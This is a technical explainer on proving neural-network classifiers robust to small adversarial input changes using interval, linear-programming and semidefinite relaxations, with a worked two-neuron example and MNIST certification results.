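# Certifying a neural network's robustness around a given input with quadratic constraints and semidefinite programming

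## The problem: proving that no nearby input changes the label

Robustness certification means proving that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a set distance of a given input. It is needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, and that a neural network mislabels although it labelled the originals correctly. Testing many changed inputs cannot rule out adversarial examples, because even a tiny ball around an image contains infinitely many points, and a proof has to cover all of them.

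Since 2018, researchers have built such proofs with semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation in which the unknown is a matrix. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, wrote each activation function of a network as a few quadratic constraints, dropped the condition that made the resulting problem hard, and solved what remained. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, still start from that formulation. Bounds based on intervals and on linear programming take less computation, so the usefulness of the semidefinite approach depends on how much more it can prove than they can.

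### The worst-case margin

The networks in question are mostly feedforward networks whose activation function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)=\max(a,0)$. An input $x^0$ with $d$ coordinates passes through $L$ hidden layers,

$$x^i=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{i-1}x^{i-1}+b^{i-1}),\qquad i=1,\dots,L,$$

where the matrices $W$ hold the trained weights and the vectors $b$ the biases. Class $j$ then receives the score $f_j(x^0)=c_j^\top x^L$, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score.

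The nearby inputs form a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around a clean input $\bar x$. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each coordinate may move by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others, so the "ball" is a box. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole shift is at most $\epsilon$. The box contains the $\ell_2$ ball of the same radius, so a certificate for the box also holds for the ball. A certificate for the ball may not hold for the box, whose corners lie at a Euclidean distance of $28\epsilon$ from $\bar x$ for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Most of the work below uses $\ell_\infty$. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that changing the norm alters only the constraint on the input, so the treatment of the hidden layers stays the same.

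Let $y$ be the correct class and $j$ a rival. The margin at $x$ is $f_y(x)-f_j(x)$, and the number that decides the matter is its smallest value over the ball,

$$m_j=\min_{x\in B_\epsilon(\bar x)}\; f_y(x)-f_j(x).$$

The network is robust at $\bar x$ if $m_j>0$ for every rival $j$. Checking this usually requires one minimisation per rival, which is nine for handwritten digits and 999 for a dataset with a thousand classes.

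The objective is linear in the last layer and the ball is convex, so the difficulty comes entirely from the ReLUs. The pairs $(a,z)=(-1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ both satisfy $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, but their midpoint $(0,\tfrac12)$ does not. The feasible set is therefore nonconvex, and a search that only moves downhill can stop at a point other than the worst one in the ball.

### Why nobody expects a fast exact method

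One exact method is to check every combination of ReLU states. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input on unchanged) or inactive (it outputs zero). With every state fixed, the network is a linear function, and for the $\ell_\infty$ ball a linear program finds the worst input consistent with those states. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations of states.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that this growth is probably unavoidable in the worst case, because finding an input that violates a linear specification is NP-complete. They encoded 3-SAT in a ReLU network. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause of three literals contains at least one true literal. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the values of a clause's literals, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$ equals 1 when at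 least one literal is true and 0 when none is, so a small ReLU network can check a whole formula.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs two gaps in the published proof. Membership in NP requires the violating input to have a short description, which nobody had shown, and the encoding of true and false by real numbers near 1 and 0 did not quite work. The repaired membership proof works by guessing the state of each ReLU instead of the input, then solving the resulting linear program. It follows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, however large the rest of the network is.

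Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a bad input exists. Robustness is the claim that none exists, and Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, classifies deciding it as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and the $\ell_\infty$ ball. The argument that the problem is in co-NP relies on the ball being defined by linear inequalities, so it does not carry over directly to $\ell_2$. The problem is still co-NP-hard for $\ell_2$, even with one hidden layer. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, for such networks, checking whether a single output stays below a threshold is co-NP-hard over any input region that contains an open set.

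### Attacks, exact verifiers and incomplete verifiers

Instead of computing the exact minimum margin, one can search for an input in the ball that gets a different label. Such a search is called an attack. It usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the margin and moves back into the ball whenever it has left it. If the attack finds such an input, the network is unsafe at $\bar x$. If it finds none, the network may still be unsafe, so the share of test inputs on which an attack succeeds is only a lower bound on the error under the worst possible attack.

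An exact, or complete, verifier either proves that no nearby input changes the label or finds a counterexample. Reluplex, an early example, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs and splits on the state of a ReLU only when necessary. Katz and colleagues ran it on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. α,β-CROWN is the strongest current tool, going by the ranking in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The tool combines bound propagation, which passes linear upper and lower bounds from layer to layer, with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases wherever the bounds are too weak.

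In practice, even a complete verifier can fail to settle an instance, because every instance in the competition has a time limit. The organisers award ten points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and none for "unknown" or a timeout, and they deduct 150 for a wrong answer. Rounding can also make a counterexample very close to the decision boundary valid in one floating-point implementation of the network and invalid in another, so the 2026 organisers checked each counterexample against a fixed reference implementation.

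An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on $m_j$. A positive bound proves robustness against class $j$. A negative bound is inconclusive, since an adversarial example may exist or the bound may just be loose. Semidefinite relaxations are incomplete verifiers, although some later methods embed them in a branching search. They run in polynomial time in the size of the network, but there are few theoretical guarantees on how often they will be inconclusive. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a constant fraction of the true robust radius unless P = NP. One therefore has to measure, for each network, whether a given relaxation is tight enough to be useful.

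### What a certificate leaves open

A pointwise certificate covers one input, one norm and one radius, so it does not transfer to other inputs. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs of one collision-avoidance network at five radii. At one input, Reluplex found an adversarial input within 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025. At another, it proved robustness out to 0.1, which took about four hours. The robust radius at the second input is therefore at least twice that at the first.

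Certified accuracy, the usual headline figure, is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier certifies. It estimates how often certification will succeed on similar data, and a new input still needs its own run. Katz and colleagues also wrote down a global version of robustness, with two copies of the network side by side and both inputs free, but could prove it only for small networks. (A bound on the global Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, also covers all inputs together, usually at a cost in tightness.)

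For an unlabelled input, the proof shows that the prediction is constant over the ball, but as Wong and Kolter (2017) note in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, that prediction may be the wrong class. The ball is also a mathematical convenience. Many successful attacks use changes that are clearly visible but look innocent, and no small norm ball contains them.

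### Interval bounds, and an example with two neurons

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound a network's outputs. If each input $x_k$ lies in $[\bar x_k-\epsilon,\ \bar x_k+\epsilon]$, then the weighted sum $w^\top x+b$ lies within $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ of its value at $\bar x$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to both ends of this interval bounds the neuron's output. These bounds become the input intervals for the next layer, where the lower bound on each weighted sum uses the lower ends for positive weights and the upper ends for negative weights, and the upper bound does the reverse. Repeating this layer by layer takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

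These intervals also divide the neurons into three kinds. If the input of a ReLU has bounds $[l,u]$ with $l \ge 0$, the neuron is stably active and behaves as the identity over the ball. If $u \le 0$, it is stably inactive and outputs zero. If $l<0<u$, the neuron is classed as unstable, and only unstable neurons make the problem nonconvex. Tighter bounds can show that a neuron classed as unstable is actually stable.

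A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the methods. Let

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad |x_1|\le\epsilon,\ |x_2|\le\epsilon.$$

Raghunathan and colleagues use this pair of neurons to compare linear and semidefinite relaxations. The pair becomes a classifier if the rival class scores $z_1+z_2$ and the correct class scores a constant, say 0.25. At the clean input $(0,0)$ the rival scores 0, so the label is correct. The margin is $0.25-(z_1+z_2)$, and the network is robust at the origin exactly when the maximum of $z_1+z_2$ over the box is below 0.25.

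We can find the true maximum of $z_1+z_2$ by considering which neurons are active. If both are active, $z_1+z_2=(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)=2x_1\le 2\epsilon$. If only the first is active, the sum is $x_1+x_2\le 2\epsilon$, and if only the second is, it is $x_1-x_2\le 2\epsilon$. If neither is active, the sum is zero. The maximum is therefore $2\epsilon$, which the input $(\epsilon,0)$ reaches. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the rival's score is at most 0.2, so the worst-case margin is 0.05 and the network is robust.

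Both weighted sums range over $[-2\epsilon,2\epsilon]$, so both neurons are unstable and each can reach $2\epsilon$. Interval arithmetic therefore bounds their sum by $4\epsilon=0.4$, far above 0.25. The sum never reaches this bound because the neurons reach $2\epsilon$ at different corners of the box, the first where $x_2=\epsilon$ and the second where $x_2=-\epsilon$.

### The triangle relaxation

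A linear program can keep track of that shared $x_2$. The idea is to replace the bent graph of each ReLU by the smallest convex region that contains it. Over an interval $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$ this region is a triangle with three sides,

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z\le\frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l},$$

where $a$ is the input of the ReLU and $z$ its output. The last inequality is the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. For a stable neuron no relaxation is necessary, because the graph is already a straight segment. With the triangles in place of the ReLUs, the $\ell_\infty$ problem has a linear objective and linear constraints only. Its feasible set contains every true computation of the network, along with some impossible ones, so its optimum is a valid bound.

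In the example $l=-2\epsilon$ and $u=2\epsilon$, and the upper sides become

$$z_1\le\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+\epsilon,\qquad z_2\le\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+\epsilon.$$

Adding them cancels $x_2$ and leaves $z_1+z_2\le x_1+2\epsilon\le 3\epsilon$. The linear program attains this value at $x=(\epsilon,0)$ with $z_1=z_2=\tfrac32\epsilon$, but each neuron in the actual network outputs $\epsilon$ there. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the bound on $z_1+z_2$ is 0.3 and the bound on the margin is $-0.05$, so the linear program fails to certify an input that is robust.

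| Method | Bound on $z_1+z_2$ | Value at $\epsilon=0.1$ | Proves robustness for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (four cases) | $2\epsilon$ | 0.2 | $\epsilon<0.125$ |
| Triangle LP | $3\epsilon$ | 0.3 | $\epsilon<0.083$ |
| Intervals | $4\epsilon$ | 0.4 | $\epsilon<0.0625$ |

The LP bound is loose because, once $x$ is fixed, the LP constrains each neuron separately. The value of $z_1$ within its triangle doesn't affect the range allowed for $z_2$, so both can be at the top of their triangles at the same time. A semidefinite program couples the two, and its bound at $\epsilon=0.1$ is just under 0.25.

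The loss can be far larger on real networks than in this toy case, and it depends heavily on the number of unstable neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues applied the LP to 1,000 test images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at $\epsilon=0.1$. On a network with 500 hidden neurons that Wong and Kolter had trained to make this bound tight, about 20% of the neurons switched state within the ball around a typical input. The LP left 22% of images uncertified and PGD succeeded on 18%, so a tighter bound could have certified at most another 4%. On a network of the same size trained with a different bound, about 75% of the neurons switched, and the LP left 97% of images uncertified although PGD succeeded on only 15%.

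### Weak duality

The derivation of $3\epsilon$ above used no optimisation software, only a sum of three inequalities. That is linear programming duality in miniature. Suppose the problem is to maximise $c^\top v$ subject to $Av\le b$. Choose non-negative multipliers $y$, one per inequality, so that the weighted sum of the left-hand sides is exactly the objective: $A^\top y=c$. Then every feasible $v$ satisfies

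$$c^\top v=y^\top Av\le y^\top b.$$

Any such $y$ is a feasible point of the dual problem, so by weak duality $y^\top b$ is a valid upper bound even if $y$ is not optimal. In the example, multiplier 1 on the two upper triangle sides and on $x_1\le\epsilon$ gives the bound $3\epsilon$. Adding multiplier $\tfrac12$ on both $x_2\le\epsilon$ and $-x_2\le\epsilon$ raises the bound to $4\epsilon$, while the coefficients of $x_2$ still cancel. The interval bound therefore comes from a feasible but suboptimal dual point of the same linear program.

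Any feasible multipliers give a valid bound, so a verifier can stop optimizing early, or choose the multipliers by a simple rule, and still have a proof. Wong and Kolter considered it impractical to solve a linear program for every image and every rival class, so they set the multipliers by a formula and computed the dual bound with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network.

### Semidefinite programs

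A symmetric matrix $X$ is positive semidefinite, written $X\succeq0$, if $v^\top Xv\ge0$ for every vector $v$. Two equivalent conditions are that $X$ has no negative eigenvalue and that its entries are the dot products of some list of vectors, $X_{ij}=\vec p_i\cdot\vec p_j$. Any weighted average of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite, so they form a convex set. A semidefinite program maximises or minimises a linear function of the entries of $X$ subject to linear constraints on those entries and $X\succeq0$. Linear programs are the special case in which $X$ is diagonal.

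What the matrix condition adds is a link between entries that no linear constraint mentions together. Take a 3 by 3 matrix with ones on the diagonal and $X_{12}=X_{13}=0.8$, and ask for the smallest possible $X_{23}$. Nothing so far constrains that entry directly. But the matrix describes three unit vectors, the first of which makes a small angle with each of the others, so the other two cannot point in opposite directions. The vector $v=(-t,1,1)$ turns this into a bound, since $v^\top Xv\ge0$ expands to

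$$X_{23}\ \ge\ 1.6\,t-\tfrac12t^2-1 \quad\text{for every number } t.$$

At $t=1$ this gives $X_{23}\ge0.1$, which is valid but weak. The best choice, $t=1.6$, raises the bound to 0.28, which is the true minimum. Every value of $t$ gives a valid bound, so $t$ has the same role as the multipliers in the linear program.

In general, write $\langle A,X\rangle$ for the sum of the products of matching entries, and let the program be to maximise $\langle C,X\rangle$ subject to $\langle A_i,X\rangle=b_i$ and $X\succeq0$. A dual feasible point is a set of numbers $y_i$ for which the matrix $S=\sum_i y_iA_i-C$ is positive semidefinite. Then

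$$\sum_i y_ib_i-\langle C,X\rangle=\langle S,X\rangle\ge0,$$

because the product $\langle S,X\rangle$ of two positive semidefinite matrices is never negative. So $\sum_i y_ib_i$ is an upper bound on the optimum, and checking it requires only a test that one matrix has no negative eigenvalue. For some semidefinite programs the best dual bound stays strictly above the true optimum, which cannot happen with a linear program that has an optimum. That costs tightness and never validity. Rounding is the more practical worry: solvers work in floating-point arithmetic, and if the matrix $S$ they return has an eigenvalue slightly below zero, the bound needs a small correction before it counts as a proof.

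## 2018: The first semidefinite certificates

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang introduced semidefinite programming to this field in 2018 with two methods. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* bounded how steeply the scores of a network with one hidden layer can change anywhere in the input space, and trained networks to keep that bound small. The bound gave only weak guarantees for networks trained in other ways. Their second method, published later that year, is the relaxation that subsequent work builds on. It describes what the network computes within a ball around a single input, and it applies to ReLU networks of any depth, however they were trained.

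Both methods compute an upper bound on the negated margin $g(x)=f_j(x)-f_y(x)$ over the ball. A negative bound certifies that the network is robust against the rival class $j$.

### Bounding the gradient everywhere

If $g$ were linear, its largest increase over the $\ell_\infty$ ball would be $\epsilon\|\nabla g\|_1$, because each input coordinate can move by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises $g$. A network's gradient varies from point to point, so a safe bound has to use the largest gradient norm in the ball. Integrating the gradient along the straight line from $\bar x$ to $x$ gives

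$$g(x)\ \le\ g(\bar x)+\epsilon\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(\bar x)}\|\nabla g(x')\|_1 .$$

With $d$ inputs, $m$ hidden neurons and no biases, $g(x)=v^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, where $v=c_j-c_y$ is the difference between the output weights of the two classes. The gradient is $W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$, where $s_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is active and 0 if it is inactive. Only $s$ depends on the input. Raghunathan and colleagues let every $s_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, whether or not some input produces that combination, and so replaced the gradient norm by

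$$\max_{s\in[0,1]^m}\|W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s\|_1=\max_{s\in[0,1]^m,\ t\in[-1,1]^d}t^\top W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s .$$

The vector $t$ picks the sign of each gradient coordinate. Multiplying two unknown vectors makes the problem nonconvex, and it closely resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Goemans and Williamson had approximated MAXCUT in 1995 with a semidefinite program that replaces each unknown number by a unit vector and each product of numbers by a dot product. The same step works here. Stack 1, $t$ and $2s-1$ into one vector, so that every entry lies between $-1$ and $1$, and collect the weights in a matrix $M$. The bound becomes

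$$g(x)\ \le\ g(\bar x)+\frac{\epsilon}{4}\max\{\langle M,P\rangle:\ P\succeq0,\ P_{ii}\le1\}.$$

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, later showed how much this last step can loosen the bound. The value of the semidefinite program is at most the quadratic maximum multiplied by Grothendieck's constant, whose exact value is unknown but below 1.783. They also proved that the quadratic maximum is hard to approximate to arbitrary accuracy. Their guarantee is only relative to the gradient bound, which can itself be far above the true worst case.

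In the two-neuron example from the previous section, the gradient norm is $|s_1+s_2|+|s_1-s_2|$, which is at most 2. The quadratic problem therefore bounds $z_1+z_2$ at the origin by $2\epsilon$, the exact answer. The semidefinite program replaces $2s_1-1$ and $2s_2-1$ with unit vectors. If these lie at an angle $\varphi$ on either side of the unit vector that represents 1, the value is $1+\cos\varphi+\sin\varphi$, which reaches its maximum of $1+\sqrt2\approx2.414$ at 45 degrees.

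Because $s$ no longer depends on the input, $M$ contains only weights. Raghunathan and colleagues could therefore solve the program once for each pair of classes, which took about ten minutes per pair, and then certify each image by just evaluating the network. However, the bound on the rise in $g$ is the same at every input, even where all the neurons are inactive and $g$ does not change.

### Training against the bound

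A training procedure needs the bound after every update of the weights, and ten minutes per pair is far too slow for that. Duality removes the need to solve the program. With $D=d+m+1$ for the size of the matrix and $\lambda^+_{\max}$ for its largest eigenvalue (or zero if all are negative),

$$\max_{P\succeq0,\ P_{ii}\le1}\langle M,P\rangle=\min_{c}\ D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(M-\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)+\sum_i\max(c_i,0).$$

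Any vector $c$ on the right gives a valid bound. Raghunathan and colleagues added the right-hand side to the training loss and trained $c$ together with the weights by gradient descent. Finding the top eigenvector for each pair of classes takes the most computation. The ten digits form 45 pairs, so at each update they drew one class at random and used only the nine pairs that contain it. The final $c$ gave a bound almost as good as the one from solving the program fully.

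The resulting network has 500 hidden neurons and mislabels 4.2% of clean MNIST test images. It comes with a proof that no $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\epsilon=0.1$ can raise the error above 35%, and a PGD attack raised it to 16%. On four networks of the same size trained in other ways, the bound was always tighter than bounds from the norms of the weight matrices. But for one of them, an adversarially trained network (one that learns from PGD's attacks during training), the bound was far too high to be useful, although PGD raised that network's error to only 11%. Such a network may have small gradients near real images and large ones elsewhere, and this method has to allow for the large ones at every image.

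### The network as quadratic constraints

Certifying a network that somebody else has trained requires a bound that uses the position of the ball. The second method of Raghunathan and colleagues leaves the gradient aside and rewrites the activation function itself. For a ReLU with input $a$, the equation $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ holds exactly when

$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z(z-a)=0 .$$

The equation $z(z-a)=0$ forces $z$ to equal either 0 or $a$, and the two inequalities select the larger. The inequalities also make $z(z-a)$ non-negative, so the weaker condition $z(z-a)\le0$ can replace the equation. Zhang (2020) uses this form in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*.

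The box also becomes quadratic. An input coordinate lies between $l$ and $u$ exactly when $(x-l)(x-u)\le0$, which rearranges to

$$x^2\le(l+u)\,x-lu .$$

Two linear inequalities would describe the same interval, but the quadratic version also limits $x^2$, and the relaxation depends on that limit. For one hidden layer the whole problem is now

$$\max_{x,z}\ v^\top z\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\ge0,\quad z\ge Wx,\quad z\odot z=z\odot(Wx),\quad x\odot x\le(l+u)\odot x-l\odot u,$$

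where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Nothing has been lost so far. The optimum is the exact worst case, and the problem is as hard as it was before.

### The lifted matrix

The next step turns every product of variables into a variable of its own. Stack the number 1, the inputs and the hidden activations into a vector $w=(1,x,z)$ and form the matrix $P=ww^\top$. Its first column contains the variables themselves, and its other entries contain all products of two variables. Write $P[x_kz_i]$ for the entry that stands for $x_kz_i$, and $P[x_k]$ for the entry that stands for $x_k$. The quadratic constraint on a ReLU then becomes a linear equation between entries of $P$. For the first neuron of the example, $z_1^2=z_1(x_1+x_2)$ becomes

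$$P[z_1^2]=P[x_1z_1]+P[x_2z_1].$$

Every constraint turns linear in this way, and so does the objective. The difficulty has moved into the requirement that $P$ be of the form $ww^\top$, which is the same as requiring that $P$ be positive semidefinite, have 1 in its top left corner and have rank one. Only the rank condition is nonconvex. Raghunathan and colleagues dropped it and kept the rest:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_P\quad & v^\top P[z]\\ \text{subject to}\quad & P[z]\ge0,\quad P[z]\ge W P[x],\\ & \mathrm{diag}\,P[zz^\top]=\mathrm{diag}\big(W P[xz^\top]\big),\\ & \mathrm{diag}\,P[xx^\top]\le(l+u)\odot P[x]-l\odot u,\\ & P[1]=1,\quad P\succeq0 .\end{aligned}$$

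Each input in the ball gives a matrix $ww^\top$ that satisfies all these constraints, so the optimum is at least the true maximum of $g$. If the optimum is negative, the network is robust against that rival class.

The triangles constrain each neuron separately, whereas the condition $P\succeq0$ applies to the whole matrix at once, including entries such as $P[z_1z_2]$ that appear in no other constraint.

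### Vectors in place of numbers

A positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products, so any feasible $P$ describes a set of vectors: $\vec e$ for the number 1, $\vec x_k$ for each input and $\vec z_i$ for each activation. The constraint $P[1]=1$ makes $\vec e$ a unit vector. A variable's value is the component of its vector along $\vec e$, so $P[z_i]=\vec z_i\cdot\vec e$, and the entry for the variable's square is the squared length of its vector. Zhang observes that $P$ has rank one exactly when all the vectors lie along $\vec e$, in which case they behave like ordinary numbers. The relaxation also allows them to point in other directions.

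The box constraint puts each $\vec x_k$ inside a ball with centre $\tfrac12(l+u)\vec e$ and radius $\tfrac12(u-l)$. For a ReLU whose input is the vector $\vec a$, the constraint $\vec z\cdot(\vec z-\vec a)=0$ makes $\vec z$ perpendicular to $\vec z-\vec a$. By the theorem that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle, $\vec z$ lies on the sphere that has $\vec a$ as its diameter. The centre of this sphere is $\tfrac12\vec a$ and its radius is $\tfrac12\|\vec a\|$, so the largest value that the activation can take is

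$$\vec z\cdot\vec e\ \le\ \tfrac12\big(\vec a\cdot\vec e+\|\vec a\|\big).$$

When $\vec a$ lies along $\vec e$, the right-hand side equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(\vec a\cdot\vec e)$. Otherwise it is too high by $(\|\vec a\|-|\vec a\cdot\vec e|)/2$. The limit on $x^2$ is important because it tightens the relaxation by keeping $\|\vec a\|$ close to $|\vec a\cdot\vec e|$.

For a single ReLU whose input is one variable in $[l,u]$, the semidefinite relaxation is never tighter than the triangle. The relaxation's upper boundary is the curve $\tfrac12\big(a+\sqrt{(l+u)a-lu}\big)$, which meets the top side of the triangle at both ends. The curve coincides with that side if $l=-u$ and otherwise lies above it between the ends. Any advantage over linear programming must therefore come from handling several neurons together.

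### The two-neuron example solved

Take again $z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ with both inputs between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The vectors that enter the two ReLUs are $\vec a_1=\vec x_1+\vec x_2$ and $\vec a_2=\vec x_1-\vec x_2$. Adding the sphere bounds for the two neurons gives

$$(\vec z_1+\vec z_2)\cdot\vec e\ \le\ \vec x_1\cdot\vec e+\tfrac12\big(\|\vec x_1+\vec x_2\|+\|\vec x_1-\vec x_2\|\big).$$

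The two lengths on the right are the diagonals of a parallelogram with sides $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$, and the squares of the diagonals add up to $2\|\vec x_1\|^2+2\|\vec x_2\|^2$. With that total fixed, the sum of the lengths is greatest when they are equal, so

$$(\vec z_1+\vec z_2)\cdot\vec e\ \le\ \vec x_1\cdot\vec e+\sqrt{\|\vec x_1\|^2+\|\vec x_2\|^2}\ \le\ \epsilon+\sqrt2\,\epsilon .$$

The program attains this value when $\vec x_1=\epsilon\vec e$ and $\vec x_2$ has length $\epsilon$ and is perpendicular to $\vec e$. For $\epsilon=1$, with rows in the order $1,x_1,x_2,z_1,z_2$, the optimal matrix is approximately

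$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&1.21&1.21\\1&1&0&1.21&1.21\\0&0&1&0.50&-0.50\\1.21&1.21&0.50&1.71&1.21\\1.21&1.21&-0.50&1.21&1.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

No input corresponds to this matrix, because its entries set $x_2$ to 0 but the square of $x_2$ to 1. The matrix has rank two.

At $\epsilon=0.1$, the semidefinite bound on $z_1+z_2$ is 0.2414, between the exact maximum of 0.2 and the linear program's bound of 0.3. If the correct class scores a constant 0.25, the semidefinite program certifies the input and the linear program does not. The semidefinite program also certifies every other radius below about 0.1036. If the correct class scores 0.22 instead, the network is still robust at $\epsilon=0.1$, but the semidefinite program cannot prove it.

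At the origin, the gradient method gives the same $(1+\sqrt2)\epsilon$, but the two methods differ at the clean input $(-1,0)$ with $\epsilon=0.1$. Both neurons are inactive throughout this ball, so $z_1+z_2$ is exactly 0. The gradient method still allows a rise of 0.2414. In the lifted program, the box constraints turn the middle expression above into $\xi+\sqrt{-2\xi-0.98}$, where $\xi$ is the value of $x_1$. The maximum of this expression is 0.01. The triangle relaxation gives exactly 0 because it is exact for stable neurons. The 2018 form of the semidefinite program is therefore tighter than the linear program at one input and slightly looser at another.

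### The gap for random weights

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the semidefinite bound's advantage over the linear programming bound can grow with the size of the network. They considered a network with one hidden layer whose $m\times d$ weight matrix has random entries of $+1$ or $-1$, with clean input 0, $\epsilon=1$ and the sum of all activations as the objective. The linear programming bound is at least $md/2$, while the semidefinite bound is with high probability at most a constant times $m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m$.

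One feasible point is enough to prove the first claim. The input of each neuron ranges from $-d$ to $d$, so the top of the triangle at $a=0$ is at height $d/2$. Setting every input to 0 and every activation to $d/2$ satisfies the linear program, and the activations add up to $md/2$. Each activation is then half of its maximum, although no single input maximizes all of them.

For the semidefinite program, the vector picture gives a limit on all the activations together. Since $\vec z_i$ lies on a sphere with diameter $\vec a_i$, it cannot be longer than $\vec a_i$. Let $\|W\|_2$ be the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Each input vector has length at most 1, so

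$$\sum_i\|\vec z_i\|^2\ \le\ \sum_i\|\vec a_i\|^2\ \le\ \|W\|_2^2\sum_k\|\vec x_k\|^2\ \le\ \|W\|_2^2\,d .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the $m$ activations is at most $\sqrt m$ times the square root of the left-hand side, which is at most $\sqrt{md}\,\|W\|_2$. The spectral norm of a random sign matrix is very likely below a constant times $\sqrt m+\sqrt d$, and substituting this bound for $\|W\|_2$ gives the result.

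The MNIST networks with one hidden layer in the experiments have 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons. For random weights of this size, $\|W\|_2$ is close to $\sqrt m+\sqrt d\approx50$, so the semidefinite bound is at most about 31,500, while the linear program's is at least 196,000. Setting each input to the sign that most of its weights share shows that the true maximum is typically at least 14,000. The semidefinite bound is therefore within a factor of about 2.3 of the true maximum, and the linear program's bound is too high by a much larger factor if the true maximum is near 14,000. Trained weights are not random, however, and the gap between the bounds can almost vanish for a network trained to suit the linear program.

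### More than one hidden layer

The construction extends to deeper networks if $w$ contains the activations of every layer. The ReLU constraints then link each layer to the one before it, and a single matrix $P$ covers the whole network.

The hidden activations also need limits on their squares, because they are the inputs of the next layer. Some limit follows automatically from the box, since no $\vec z_i$ is longer than its $\vec a_i$, but it becomes weak after a few layers. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore ran interval arithmetic through the network first. If it shows that an activation lies between $l$ and $u$, they add the constraint

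$$P[z^2]\le(l+u)P[z]-lu,$$

the same one that describes the input box. For a neuron that may be inactive, $l=0$, and the constraint confines $\vec z$ to a ball whose diameter is $u\vec e$. A smaller $u$ leaves less room for a component perpendicular to $\vec e$.

Without these constraints on the intermediate layers, the certificates in the experiments were vacuous, since the program could not rule out an error above 90%. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) later solved an equivalent program for the same networks with tighter intervals from CROWN, a bound-propagation method. For the adversarially trained network, it certified 91.0% of 500 test images, up from 82% in 2018, and PGD failed to change the label on 93.4%. Much of the 2018 gap between the certified share and the PGD result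 on this network therefore came from loose intervals.

### Results on MNIST

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation at $\epsilon=0.1$ on three networks, using the same 1,000 random test images for each. None of the networks had been trained with the relaxation. The first two are the networks with 500 hidden neurons from the previous section. Raghunathan and colleagues had trained one on the gradient bound, and Wong and Kolter had trained the other on a linear-programming bound. The third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. Its training objective combined the ordinary loss on clean images with the loss under PGD attack and contained no certificate.

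| Share of images at $\epsilon=0.1$ | Trained on the gradient bound | Trained on the LP bound | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled under the PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Not certified by the lifted SDP | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Not certified by the LP | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Not certified by the gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The true worst-case error of each network lies between the error rate found by the attack and the lowest certified upper bound. For the adversarially trained network, this range is 9% to 18%, whereas the linear program had proved nothing. The older certificates work only on the networks trained for them, and even on those the lifted program gives a tighter bound, 20% against 35% on the first network and 20% against 22% on the second.

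Some of the images without a certificate are probably vulnerable. Raghunathan and colleagues measured how far PGD could lower the margin on each image. The average remaining margin was 4.5 on the certified images and only 1.2 on the others, many of which came so close to a wrong label that a stronger attack might well succeed. This suggests that part of the difference between 9% and 18% comes from the weakness of the attack, though the histogram of margins doesn't show how much.

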